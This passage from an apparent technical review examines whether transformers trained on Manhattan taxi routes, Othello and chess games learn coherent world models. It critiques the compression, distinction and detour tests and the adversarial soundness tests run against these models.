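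Compression is a different matter, because a preference that depends only on the current state is the same after both prefixes. The shortest route from an intersection to a destination does not depend on how the taxi got to the intersection. An ideal imitator of shortest routes would dislike the same turns after both prefixes and pass. (The backward walks can, however, produce wandering prefixes that never occur among shortest routes, and for these the training data do not settle what an ideal imitator would predict.)

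The case is clearer for the model that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks. Each training ride started at a random intersection, had a random length and took a random street at every step, and the place where it stopped became its destination. The ideal next-token probabilities therefore depend only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. The two prefixes in the compression test have equal lengths, so the ideal probabilities after them are identical. Preference can't explain this model's failures, except where an ideal probability is so close to the threshold that a small error moves the model's probability across it for one prefix but not the other.

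The objection is stronger for noisy shortest paths, the third kind of training data that Vafa and colleagues used. They simulated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways and finding the shortest routes each time. A taxi that has already avoided an avenue is probably driving in a version of the city where that avenue is slow. Two prefixes can therefore lead to the same intersection with the same destination but suggest different traffic, so an ideal predictor should assign different probabilities to the next turns. It could fail the compression test even with a correct map of the streets. Human games pose a similar problem, because two openings that reach the same board may be typical of different kinds of player.

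A failed test is still a problem for someone who wants to use the model as a map. A driver facing a closed street needs to know which worse routes exist, and a model that gives them the same negligible probability as impossible routes is little help. The objection concerns what caused the failure, which matters for inferring that the model contains a garbled map.

### Worlds that are unknown, infinite or random

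Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their tests is the restriction to deterministic finite automata. This restriction has three parts, some more serious than others.

The need to know the world's rules is probably the worst limitation, since it excludes the scientific fields where a recovered world model would be most useful. Without the rules, nobody can list the true boundary between two states, so the distinction test is impossible. The compression test requires only pairs of prefixes known to lead to the same state, which researchers can sometimes identify without knowing the rest of the rules. For example, the order of the statements in a seating puzzle doesn't matter, so any two orderings of the same statements form a suitable pair.

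Whether a world has finitely many states matters less than it seems to, because the boundary between two prefixes is defined for any set of valid sequences. For example, correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth require infinitely many states, but two closing brackets are still valid after two opening brackets and invalid after one, and a model can be tested on that difference without a DFA. A world whose sequences have a maximum length always has finitely many states.

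Randomness is harder to deal with, because the tests consider only whether a continuation is possible. Suppose the first token names a coin, A or B, and the later tokens record its tosses. Coin A is fair and coin B lands heads 90% of the time. Every string of heads and tails is possible with either coin, so the boundary between them is empty. The distinction test therefore treats both coins as the same state, and a model that ignored which coin was in use would score no worse on it.

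The natural repair is to compare probabilities. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young took this approach in the late 1980s in their work on what are now called causal states. Two prefixes belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability distribution over futures:

s₁ ~ s₂ if and only if P(x | s₁) = P(x | s₂) for every continuation x.

This is the Myhill-Nerode relation with "equally probable" in place of "equally valid". A and B are now in different states, since the next toss is heads with probability 0.5 after one and 0.9 after the other. The prefixes "A, heads" and "A, tails" are in the same state, because past tosses of a coin with a known bias don't affect future ones. In the simulated traffic, a taxi's causal state includes the intersection, the destination and whatever its route reveals about the traffic.

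A trained network can't be expected to satisfy exact equality, so the test needs a tolerance. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, keep the automaton but replace the yes-or-no comparison with a measure of divergence, the distance between two sets of probabilities. In their terms, a model (ε, δ)-matches an automaton if it meets two conditions. After any two prefixes that lead to the same state, its predictions must diverge by at most ε. After prefixes that lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to the continuations that the automaton treats differently must diverge by at least δ.

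These conditions correspond to compression and distinction but don't use a threshold. Probabilities of 2% and 0.8% now count as a small difference, and 2% and 90% as a large one. But the predictor's preferences affect the results even more than before. A predictor that rightly adjusts to the traffic can violate the first condition even when it accepts the same turns after both prefixes.

### Older uses of distinguishing strings

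For decades, computer scientists have used strings that distinguish between states, mostly to learn an automaton or to check one. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown automaton through queries about whether chosen strings belong to its language. As Bhattamishra and colleagues describe it, the algorithm keeps a list of prefixes, which represent states, and a list of test continuations. It treats two prefixes as the same state until a test continuation separates them. In the small disk game, the prefixes 1 and 2 look the same until 11 is added to the list of continuations. Conformance testing, which engineers use for software such as communication protocols, checks whether a device follows a known automaton. A classic method drives the device into each state and then applies distinguishing strings. This is close to what Vafa and colleagues do, but the classic method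 checks every state and relies on a known limit on how many states the device has. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from trained recurrent neural networks by using the networks to answer L*'s queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues have since extended the approach to transformers trained on eleven small formal languages. When a transformer had learned its language imperfectly, the extracted automaton helped them find strings that the transformer got wrong.

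## Results on models trained on taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues applied the compression and distinction tests mainly to three transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan. They started from records of taxi rides released by the New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission. After removing duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, they had 3,358,737 rides from the first three months of 2014. The records give the pickup and dropoff points but not the streets taken, so the researchers moved each point to the nearest intersection on a map and filled in the route themselves.

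The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street here is a one-way link between two intersections, so a two-way block counts twice. Each street has one of eight compass directions.

### Three kinds of route

The first training set uses the shortest route by distance for each ride. The second, noisy shortest paths, uses the shortest routes under 50 simulated traffic patterns. Each pattern adds a random amount to the length of each street. This amount averages the street's own length and varies little around that average. If the lengths are in metres, an 80-metre block becomes about 160 metres, give or take 9. The simulated traffic therefore changes the shortest route mostly where another route was already nearly as short.

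The third set, the random walks, ignores the taxi records. The walks have lengths between 3 and 100.

| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Model kept for testing | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million parameters, 12 layers | until predictions on held-out routes got worse |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers | 5 |
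| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers | 1 |

Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large transformer on each set of routes and kept the one that predicted held-out routes better. Both follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but were trained from random parameters on the routes alone. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and the test routes.

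The Manhattan models have a vocabulary of intersections, compass directions and an end token, and have never processed an English sentence, so their scores are not evidence of what a chatbot has learned about New York. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of seating puzzles but did not test it on Manhattan, and they did not test Claude at all. Some press coverage still attributed the results to well-known chatbots. Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* names GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as examples of the models that failed, then describes their directions through New York. MIT's press release *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), which has the same quotations, mentions GPT-4 only as another system built on transformers.

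### Valid routes and low compression scores

The three models are good at finding routes. Vafa and colleagues gave them new origin-destination pairs and took the most probable token at each step. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were the shortest under at least one of the 50 simulated traffic patterns.

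The compression and distinction tests gave very different results. All the scores in this table are percentages:

| Model | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

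(The next-token scores are rounded, and none of the models was perfect. The state probe is linear and reads the taxi's current intersection from the last layer.)

The compression scores are reproducible. Beckmann and colleagues ran the test again on the released models and got 10.1%, 5.4% and 52.4%.

The two models trained on shortest routes did badly on all the new metrics. About two thirds of the differences they drew between states were false, and they missed more than three quarters of the real ones. The random-walk model's results are harder to interpret because it failed half of the compression pairs even though its distinction scores are almost perfect. Those scores mean that after nearly any prefix, its probabilities separate possible short sequences of turns from impossible ones.

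The state probe had already put the models in roughly this order. Its error rate was 9% for the shortest-path model, 8% for the noisy one and 1% for the random-walk one. These rates did not show how much the models' behaviour would differ.

The two groups of tests also use different prefixes. The next-token test and the probe use held-out routes of the kind each model was trained on, while the compression and distinction tests use backward random walks. A shortest-path model was not trained on such wandering routes, so some of the gap between its scores on the old and new tests could come from unfamiliar prefixes rather than the new tests' greater sensitivity. This matters less for the random-walk model, although its test routes are unusual in another way.

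### Longer continuations and farther destinations

The random-walk model's compression score falls from 100% with one-token continuations to 50% with the full boundary, which could reflect either a bad map or occasional errors on long routes. To investigate, Beckmann and colleagues took pairs of 12-move routes that meet at the same intersection and changed only the destination. When the destination was 1 to 4 moves away, 98% of the pairs passed the compression test, and at 5 to 11 moves all of them did. The score then fell steadily, to 70% at 31 to 45 moves and 17% at 61 to 99 moves. Over the same range, moves along nonexistent streets rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

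The length of the continuations can't fully explain the drop in score. The score fell from 70% for destinations 31 to 45 moves away to 17% for the farthest ones, while the median continuation grew only from 83 to 85 moves. Distance to the destination seems to make the task harder in itself.

Distant destinations are also rare in the training data. A random walk doubles back so often that its median destination is only 9 moves from its origin by the shortest route. But the compression test mostly uses distant destinations. The overall score of 50% is therefore an average over near destinations, where the model almost always passes, and far ones, where it usually fails.

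This is still a failure of recovery, and a navigation tool that works only for short trips is of limited use. But the failures occur mostly where training data are sparse. A map that was garbled throughout would probably cause errors on short trips too.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-path model's compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets. They do not explain the correlation. It may simply be that when more streets lead out of an intersection, there are more continuations on which two prefixes can differ.

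### The acceptance threshold

Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests on a smaller sample with thresholds above and below the usual 1%. Each cell gives the compression score followed by distinction recall, both in per cent:

| Threshold | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 / 16 | 4 / 20 | 16 / 100 |
| 1% | 10 / 18 | 8 / 26 | 46 / 100 |
| 0.01% | 36 / 29 | 29 / 34 | 79 / 97 |
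| 0.0001% | 70 / 29 | 70 / 23 | 99 / 11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model has an incoherent world model at every threshold. For the random-walk model, they cite the lowest and highest thresholds in the table. At 0.0001%, the model passes nearly every compression test, but only because it accepts so many impossible turns that it can hardly distinguish any two states. At 10%, its distinction recall is perfect, but 84% of the compression pairs fail.

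The results at 0.01% and under top-p acceptance at 99.9% weaken this argument, because these settings are no more arbitrary than 1%. At 0.01%, the random-walk model passes 79% of the compression pairs and finds 97% of the real differences, with almost no false ones. Under top-p acceptance, it has a compression score of 73% and perfect distinction scores.

A perfect model would score 100% on all three measures at any reasonable threshold, so the random-walk model has not recovered Manhattan exactly. But Vafa and colleagues describe their transformers as "very far from recovering the true street map", which is too strong for the random-walk model. The description fits the other two models much better. Their distinction recall does not exceed 34% at any threshold, and their compression scores are respectable only when the threshold is too low for the scores to mean much.

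Top-k acceptance is poorly suited to maps and makes even the ranking of the models unclear. With k = 2, the shortest-path and random-walk models both score 21% for compression.

### A map drawn from the models' routes

Because these scores are hard to picture, Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. They sampled one route from each model for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, then ran an algorithm that searches for a street network in which those routes would be possible.

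The algorithm keeps the real intersections in their real places and reconstructs only the streets. It begins with no streets and follows each route from its origin, one direction at a time. If the reconstructed map already has a street in that direction, the algorithm follows it. If only the real map has one, the algorithm adds that street. If neither map has one, it adds a false street. To choose where the false street ends, it tries every intersection within a set distance and picks the one from which it can follow the remaining directions for longest.

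Three constraints keep the map readable. No two streets leaving an intersection can have the same direction, and the number and length of outgoing streets are limited. The published map allows up to four streets out of each intersection, the largest number at any real intersection, and each street can reach up to half a mile. The algorithm produces only real streets when it is run on valid routes alone.

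In the street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes, some streets are labeled "north-west" but head east, and others would need flyovers to cross other streets.

Vafa and colleagues built a control to test whether a few errors could spoil a map drawn from thousands of routes. They took valid routes and changed one direction at random in 20% of them, to match the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes.

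The control is a stronger comparison than it looks because it has more routes with an impossible turn than the random-walk model does, yet still gives a cleaner map. According to Beckmann and colleagues, only about 8.5% of the model's routes between such pairs use a street that does not exist. Most of its other invalid routes stay on real streets but fail to end at the destination.

However, the control reproduces only one kind of error. After a single changed direction, the rest of the route still follows real streets from the next intersection on the original route, so the algorithm can usually repair the damage with a short false street between neighbouring intersections. If a model instead misplaces the taxi by ten blocks and continues from there, its later directions fit the streets around the wrong position, and the best repair is a long false street across the map. A model with a perfect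 set of streets could produce such a drawing if it sometimes mistook one intersection for another. The control rules out isolated slips but not this explanation, which Beckmann and colleagues later argued for after finding what they call a faithful internal map in the same model.

The strange shapes also come partly from the algorithm. A transformer outputs only a direction, and the algorithm sets where the street ends. A street labelled "north-west" that runs east is evidence that the model turned north-west where no such street exists, but the eastward course is the algorithm's estimate of what happened next.

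The maps also depend on which routes were used to draw them. More than 95% of the models' routes were valid when the origins and destinations resembled those in the training data, but between 65% and 80% were valid for the random pairs that Vafa and colleagues used for the main maps. For the random-walk model, the random pairs were also much farther apart, with a median distance of 32 moves compared with 9 in training.

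To address this objection, Vafa and colleagues made another set of maps from 50,000 routes between pairs like those in training. False streets still appeared, so the unfamiliar pairs were not the only cause. But a false street stays on the map even if the model gets the same turn right in every other route. An imperfect model's map gets more tangled as routes are added, and one made from 50,000 routes will look bad even if errors are rare. The number of false streets is therefore a poor measure of how much of the city a model has learned.

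Finally, the drawings leave out many routes. The algorithm abandons a route if it needs a new street at an intersection that already has the maximum number, or if the route ends somewhere other than its stated destination. With the limits used for the published map, the algorithm abandoned 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes, or 31%. Only 20% were invalid, so it must have abandoned some valid routes too, probably because false streets had already filled some intersections to the limit of four. Relaxing the limits to eight streets and one mile reduced the number of abandoned routes to 1,323. Across all three models and all the settings, the algorithm abandoned between 18% and 35% of the routes.

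I would put less weight on the maps than on the scores.

 

### Othello

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Othello-GPT from Li and colleagues, who call their random games synthetic. The scores are again percentages:

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Championship games | 0 | 65 | 27 |
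| Synthetic games | 98 | 99 | 100 |

The synthetic-game model comes close to recovering the game, and it shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can pass both tests. The championship model failed essentially every compression pair, and its recall of 27% is less impressive beside the 14% of an untrained network. (The untrained network probably scores above zero because it spreads its probability over about 60 squares. Each gets a little under 2%, close enough to the 1% threshold for random variation to decide which ones count as accepted.)

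Vafa and colleagues write that the two models perform similarly on the older tests, but this is true only of the share of correct answers. The championship model predicted an illegal move about three times in a 60-move game, hundreds of times as often as the synthetic-game model, and its probe error was more than five times as high. The older tests therefore already showed that the championship model was weaker, though they did not show that it would fail at compression altogether.

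The test favoured the model trained on synthetic games, because the test boards for both Othello models come from random games like the ones it was trained on. The other model was trained on championship games, and many of the test openings are moves no championship player would choose. The 98% score is also not directly comparable with the 50% for Manhattan, where the test favours distant destinations that seldom appear in the training data. A fairer comparison would test the taxi model on routes drawn from its training distribution, or the Othello model on positions far outside its own.

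### Whether random data teach more

For both taxi routes and Othello, the model trained on random sequences did best. In MIT's press release, Vafa suggests this is because two computers playing Othello at random would in theory show the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. On the map, a random walk takes every street out of an intersection equally often, whereas a shortest route to a given destination nearly always leaves an intersection by the same street. Next-token training on shortest routes therefore lowers the probability of all the other streets, whether they exist or not.

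The random sets are also the largest, so their size, rather than their randomness, could explain the results. For Othello, the two explanations can't be separated. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of about 140,000 championship games, and the synthetic set is nearly 180 times as large as that training set. More human games might have helped a great deal, as they did for the chess models of Toshniwal and colleagues.

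Among the Manhattan models, the noisy model had 14 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model and about 17 times as many parameters, but its compression score was no better and its distinction recall was only 24%, compared with 20%. It also did far worse than the random-walk model, which has the same size and design. The total amount of training does not explain that gap, because the noisy model went through its data five times and so processed about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. The number of different routes may matter, since the random-walk set has three times as many.

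Model size does not explain it either. Beckmann and colleagues tested a random-walk model with 48 much narrower layers, which comes to roughly 87 million parameters, about the same as the shortest-path model. The narrower model's compression score was 52%.

In chess, models trained on random games can do worse than models trained on games by people or strong engines, so random data are not always better. Balogh and Jelasity trained models on both kinds of games, then played against them and recorded the share of games in which each model made an illegal move. Against an opponent that chose random legal moves, the share was 67% for a model trained on 10 million random games, 15% for one trained on 8 million engine games, and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. When the training sets had 500,000 games each, it was 95% for the model trained on random games and 82% for the model trained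 on high-quality games.

The order partly reversed when the opponent played the legal moves that the model ranked highest. The model trained on 10 million random games then made an illegal move in 17% of games, the engine-game model in 19% and the human-game model in 29%. One possible reason for the difference is that a model trained on good play beats a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer turns in which to make a mistake.

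These experiments measure soundness, so they don't penalize a model for leaving out valid moves. Training on random games has its clearest advantage in the compression and distinction tests, because random games include valid moves that skilled players avoid. For someone who only wants legal moves in ordinary play, skilled players' games may be the better training data.

### Whether the tests penalise good driving

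If random data help mainly by including bad moves, the tests may be unfair to models trained on good ones. The distinction test is unfair in this way. A program that had the complete map of Manhattan but gave all its probability to the next turn on the shortest route would miss real differences between states at any threshold, because it would give every other turn a probability of zero.

The same program would also lose precision. Suppose two taxis are at different corners, both with streets leading north and east, but the first needs to go east and the second north. The program accepts "east" at the first corner and rejects it at the second. The test counts this as a false difference, because "east" is valid at both.

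A model that perfectly imitated shortest routes could therefore get low distinction scores even with a perfect map. Vafa and colleagues compare their models with the true world, which scores 100% on everything, but they give no score for such an imitator. It is therefore unclear how much the shortest-path model's low scores, 20% recall and 35% precision, reflect errors in its map of the streets. This baseline would be easy to compute by running the same test on a standard route-finding program.

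The compression score is better evidence, because this program would pass on every pair, whereas the shortest-path model passed on only 10%. The wandering prefixes may explain some of the model's failures.

Researchers can detect impossible turns without setting a threshold or constructing an artificial prefix. When Beckmann and colleagues let the models generate routes between randomly chosen intersections, the shortest-path model left the street network on 28% of rides and the noisy model on 25%. A preference for short routes can't explain a turn into a street that does not exist. Some of these intersections may have been rare in the taxi records, which would help explain the errors, but a model that had recovered the map would not make them.

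## Detours and adversarial moves

A navigation program also has to cope with a driver who misses a turn. To test this, Vafa and colleagues gave each Manhattan model an origin and a destination and took its most probable token at each step. With probability p at each step, they replaced that token with a detour, and the model had to continue from there. A random detour is a valid move drawn at random. An adversarial detour is the valid move to which the model gives the lowest probability. After every detour there was still a valid route to the destination within the limit of 100 moves, so a perfect navigator would finish every ride. The score is the share of rides that reach the destination through valid moves, even if the route is indirect.

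This test leaves every street on the map of New York City open, although MIT's press release describes it as adding detours to the map. A model can therefore return to the intersection and take the turn it originally predicted.

### Wrong turns in Manhattan

The columns give the probability of a detour at each step, and the scores are percentages:

| Model | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
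|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

A detour probability of 1% applies to every move, so the chance of at least one detour grows with the length of the ride. Routes in the shortest-path training data average about 38 moves. If the test rides are similar, about 68% of them contain no detour. The model completed 69% of rides validly, which is about what one would expect if a single detour were always enough to make a ride invalid.

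The standard errors, up to 5 percentage points, suggest that each score comes from roughly 100 rides. The differences between random and adversarial detours for the two shortest-path models are therefore too small to mean much. The random-walk model does seem to perform worse with adversarial detours than with random ones, but only when detours replace at least half of its moves.

The detours caused two of the navigation models to fail, though MIT's press release says that all of them failed. The random-walk model was unaffected when the test program replaced 10% of its moves, and it still finished 97% of rides when random detours replaced half of them.

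Vafa and colleagues attribute the breakdowns to incoherent world models. They note that the random-walk model does best both here and on the compression and distinction tests, and take this as a sign that those tests measure something useful. But the agreement is only rough, since the random-walk model fails half of the compression pairs yet hardly ever gets lost after a wrong turn.

Part of the explanation is that its rides are easier. Vafa and colleagues evaluated each model on trips like those in its training data, which for this model are mostly short, whereas the compression test mostly uses the distant destinations that it handles worst. (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) later used a harder version of the detour test, with 75% random detours on trips between unfamiliar pairs of places.)

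Random detours also give the random-walk model an advantage, because the resulting prefixes resemble its training data. The shortest-path model's training data almost never contain prefixes with pointless turns.

### Replaced moves in Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on the championship and synthetic-game versions of Othello-GPT, replacing some of a model's moves with other legal ones. Without detours, both models finished every game validly. With random detours, the championship model finished 66% of games when 1% of its moves were replaced and 5% when 10% were replaced. With adversarial detours at the same rates, it finished 70% and 1%. The synthetic-game model finished between 96% and 99% of games with both kinds of detour, even when they replaced half of its moves.

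The championship model's perfect score without detours is misleading. Every Othello game starts from the same position, and a model that always plays its top choice varies its games very little, so the 100% may come from only a few different games. Li and colleagues had found that the model's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time on real championship games. If those errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would have no illegal moves. Errors probably cluster, so the true share would be somewhat higher, but still close to the 5% that the model scored with 10% random detours.

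The detours took the model off the few lines it plays well and into positions where it was already unreliable, including many from the kind of game it was trained on. They may therefore not have created a new weakness.

### Testing soundness in chess

Balogh and Jelasity turned the idea of forcing a model off its usual course into a test of soundness. Let m(s) be the single move that a model chooses after a sequence s, and let W(s) be the set of moves that are valid there. The model is sound if

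m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid sequence s after which at least one move is possible.

This definition needs no acceptance threshold and doesn't require the world to be a finite automaton. A single illegal reply after a valid sequence disproves soundness, but proving it would require checking far too many sequences.

They trained 24 chess models with the GPT-2 design and 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Three of the training sets contain random games, and three contain games by people or chess engines. One objective is ordinary next-token prediction. Another, the "legal-move objective", gives the model every legal next token at each point and trains it to divide its probability equally among them. This shows the model which moves are impossible, which a record of games does not. The other two objectives add a board probe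 to each of these and train the model and the probe together.

The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in games they had not seen, so by the next-token test they had all practically mastered the rules.

Balogh and Jelasity then had a program play White against each model. The program makes only legal moves, and it wins if the model replies with an illegal one or declares the game over too early. Each game starts with 10 moves from a training game, and there are 1,000 such openings per model. Without these openings, a model that always plays its top choice would repeat the same game against any deterministic opponent.

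The program has five ways of choosing White's moves. The table gives the results for two models trained on 10 million random games. Each percentage is the share of games in which the program forced an error. The number in brackets is the average length of all games, counting both sides' moves after the opening.

| How the program chooses White's move | Next-token objective | Legal-move objective |
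|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% (107) | 87% (131) |
| The legal move the model ranks highest | 17% (47) | 90% (126) |
| The legal move the model ranks lowest | 52% (97) | 90% (124) |
| The move after which a board probe is most wrong | 54% (44) | 81% (113) |
| Lookahead for illegal replies | 97% (52) | 99% (81) |

Lookahead is the strongest method against every model. For each legal move, the program finds the illegal reply to which the model gives the highest probability. It then plays the move with the highest such probability. Lookahead is slow, taking about 29 seconds per game against the next-token model in the table, compared with 1.5 seconds for playing the model's lowest-ranked moves.

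The 97% includes two kinds of error. The model made an illegal move in about 45% of the games and declared the game over too early in about 50%. Both break the rules, but ending a game early is a different failure from moving a piece illegally.

White can apply the adversarial detour of Vafa and colleagues at every turn by playing the legal move that the model ranks lowest. Balogh and Jelasity found that this strategy generally did about as well as random moves, but worse against the next-token model in the table. They suggest that a model barely distinguishes between improbable moves, so choosing the least probable one is much like choosing at random. This is especially likely for a model trained on random games, which should give all legal moves similar probabilities.

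Adversarial detours are a weak attack when the model always plays its most probable move, but they can be effective when it samples its replies. When Balogh and Jelasity let the same model sample from its four most probable tokens, lowest-ranked moves forced an error in 94% of games and random moves in 70%. The strange positions may make illegal replies more probable without making any of them the top choice, in which case only sampling would reveal the problem.

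### Why models of good play look sound

Models trained with the next-token objective on large collections of good games were much harder to force into errors. Lookahead forced an error in only about 38% of games against the model trained on 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess.

Many of this model's errors may accurately reflect its training data. When White played the moves that the model ranked highest, the model made an illegal move in 3% of games and ended the game too early in 21%. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns or both agree to a draw. A model that ends a losing game early may be reproducing the resignations in those games. Balogh and Jelasity call this overfitting to errors in the dataset, but resigning is a legal way to end a game that their version of the rules leaves out.

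They also suspected that the model looked sound because good play keeps a game close to familiar positions. To test this, they replaced the openings with sequences of random legal moves. The table shows how often each method then forced an error from the Lichess model:

| White's moves | 10 moves from a training game | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
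| The model's top choice | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| Lookahead | 38% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

The model follows the rules of chess much less reliably after 60 random moves than after 10 sensible ones, even though the rules are the same. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that it has not captured the abstract rules. Their conclusion is fair if learning the rules means being able to apply them in any legal position.

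The random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, so the comparison changes two things. The average Lichess game lasts about 70 moves, so play that starts after move 60 soon reaches a stage that many training games never reached. A comparison with 60-move openings from human games would show how much of the increase comes from the random moves alone.

### Failures after move 150

Balogh and Jelasity also plotted the share of games in which the model had failed by each move. Many of the curves rise sharply after move 150, most noticeably for models trained with the legal-move objective on large datasets. The researchers had removed games longer than 150 moves from the training sets. They think the rise suggests that the models have no abstract representation of the board that works regardless of game length.

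A less dramatic explanation is that the model receives partly arbitrary input at move 151. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions that no training game reaches. That input could cause errors even if the model had tracked the board perfectly until then. Every training game also ends by move 150, so the data wrongly imply that all chess games do.

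To check whether their results depended on the design, Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models using the design of Meta's LLaMA language models. LLaMA rotates parts of the activations by an angle that depends on the position, instead of using separate numbers for each position, and the same formula works at any length. Some of these models played legal moves beyond move 150, particularly those with the legal-move objective, which supports the idea that position numbers cause part of the problem. But the LLaMA models still showed a strong bias towards the 150-move limit, and most of their errors came before it. Lookahead forced an error in 66% of games against the LLaMA version of the Lichess model, compared with about 38% for the GPT-2 version.

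The length limit makes training objectives hard to compare by their final error rates. Against random moves, the Lichess model trained with the next-token objective failed in 11% of games, and the one trained with the legal-move objective failed in 91%. But on ordinary human games, the legal-move model made fewer illegal moves, 0.02% compared with 0.15%.

The next-token model's games against a random opponent lasted about 50 moves on average. A model trained to treat all legal moves alike doesn't learn to prefer winning moves, and its games averaged about 132 moves, so many of them must have come close to the limit or passed it. Balogh and Jelasity found illegal moves or premature endings in only 17% of this model's games. They don't explain its other failures, which would be consistent with malformed output after move 150.

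Models trained on the legal-move objective often last longer before making an error. In the earlier table, lookahead almost always forces an error from both models trained on 10 million random games, but it needs 81 moves on average against the legal-move model and 52 against the next-token model. This advantage requires a lot of data. With 500,000 random games, lookahead needs 19 moves against the legal-move model and 21 against the next-token model.

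Balogh and Jelasity say that the legal-move objective can make games nearly three times as long, and take this as evidence of resilience. The longest increases are poor evidence, because the averages include games that ended legally. When White plays the model's top-ranked moves, for example, the average rises from 47 moves to 126, but 83% of the shorter games ended without any error. A better measure would be the share of illegal replies at each stage, among games still in progress.

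### A readable board that does not prevent illegal moves

One of the five attacks uses Balogh and Jelasity's state probe, which reads the contents of all 64 squares from the model's last layer. The attacking program plays whichever move makes the probe least accurate. If the model used the same information to choose its moves, making the probe less accurate should lead to illegal replies. The attack reduced the probe's accuracy, but it caused fewer errors than random moves did in the next-token model trained on 10 million random games.

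When this attack succeeded, they checked the model's illegal move against the board the probe had read. For the same model, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. The model made the other 86% even though its last layer contained enough information to rule them out.

Training the model and the probe together improved the probe's accuracy without making the model's moves more reliable. The probe's accuracy on pieces rose from 88% to 100% on ordinary test games, but lookahead still forced an error in 98% of games, compared with 97% before.

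Balogh and Jelasity also compared gradients. For a given set of activations, a gradient shows which small change would most increase an error. The gradients of the model's next-token error and the probe's error were almost at right angles in all 24 models, so the small change that most increases one error has little effect on the other. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the gradients have 768 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to a right angle. The result shows that the two errors have little in common, but only a much larger overlap would have stood out from chance.

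Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe reads has no influence on which move the model predicts. That goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't alter the activations to see whether the moves changed, as Li and colleagues had done for Othello. They also read the board only from the last layer, and a model could use its board in earlier layers and leave a readable but unused copy in the last one. They do show that a model can predict illegal moves even when the probe reads every square correctly.

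### A wrong map or an unfamiliar route

The shortest-path model's collapse has at least two plausible causes. The model may have learned some streets wrongly and avoided them on its usual routes. Or it may have learned the streets correctly, but its method of tracking the taxi's position may work only on efficient routes and fail after a pointless turn. In either case, the model would do well on ordinary rides and badly after one detour, so these failures alone don't show that the models contain a faulty map or faulty rules.

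Unfamiliar sequences are a less convincing explanation for the errors of the chess model trained on 10 million random games, because any legal move could occur at any point in its training data. Lookahead also usually made it fail long before the 150-move limit. Some of its mistakes must come from gaps in how it applies the rules.

But the attack can succeed 97% of the time even if the gaps are small, because lookahead searches many positions. If White has about 30 legal moves on each of 26 turns, the program examines 780 possible positions in a game. On ordinary test games, this model makes an illegal move 0.14% of the time. Even if its errors were no more common than that and fell at random, about one of the 780 positions would produce an illegal reply. The attack proves that the model is unsound, but its success rate is a poor measure of how much of chess the model has learned.

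The type of error sometimes indicates its cause. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square is representing the board incorrectly. Balogh and Jelasity found that other errors were more common, such as choosing a piece that is blocked or that can't answer a check. These could come from an incorrect representation of either the board or the rules. Models trained on random games had particular trouble with king moves. The legality of a king move depends on every enemy piece that might attack the destination square, so these moves would be difficult even for a model that represents the board accurately.

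Choosing detours more carefully could at least separate unfamiliarity from the other causes of a collapse. For the noisy-shortest-path model, a tester could substitute a turn only when the whole prefix, including the new turn, still follows a shortest route under one of the 50 simulated traffic patterns. These prefixes would resemble the training data, so a collapse would be harder to blame on unfamiliar routes. The directions alone would still not show whether the model was wrong about where a street was or where the taxi was.

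## Language models given logic puzzles and other consistency tests

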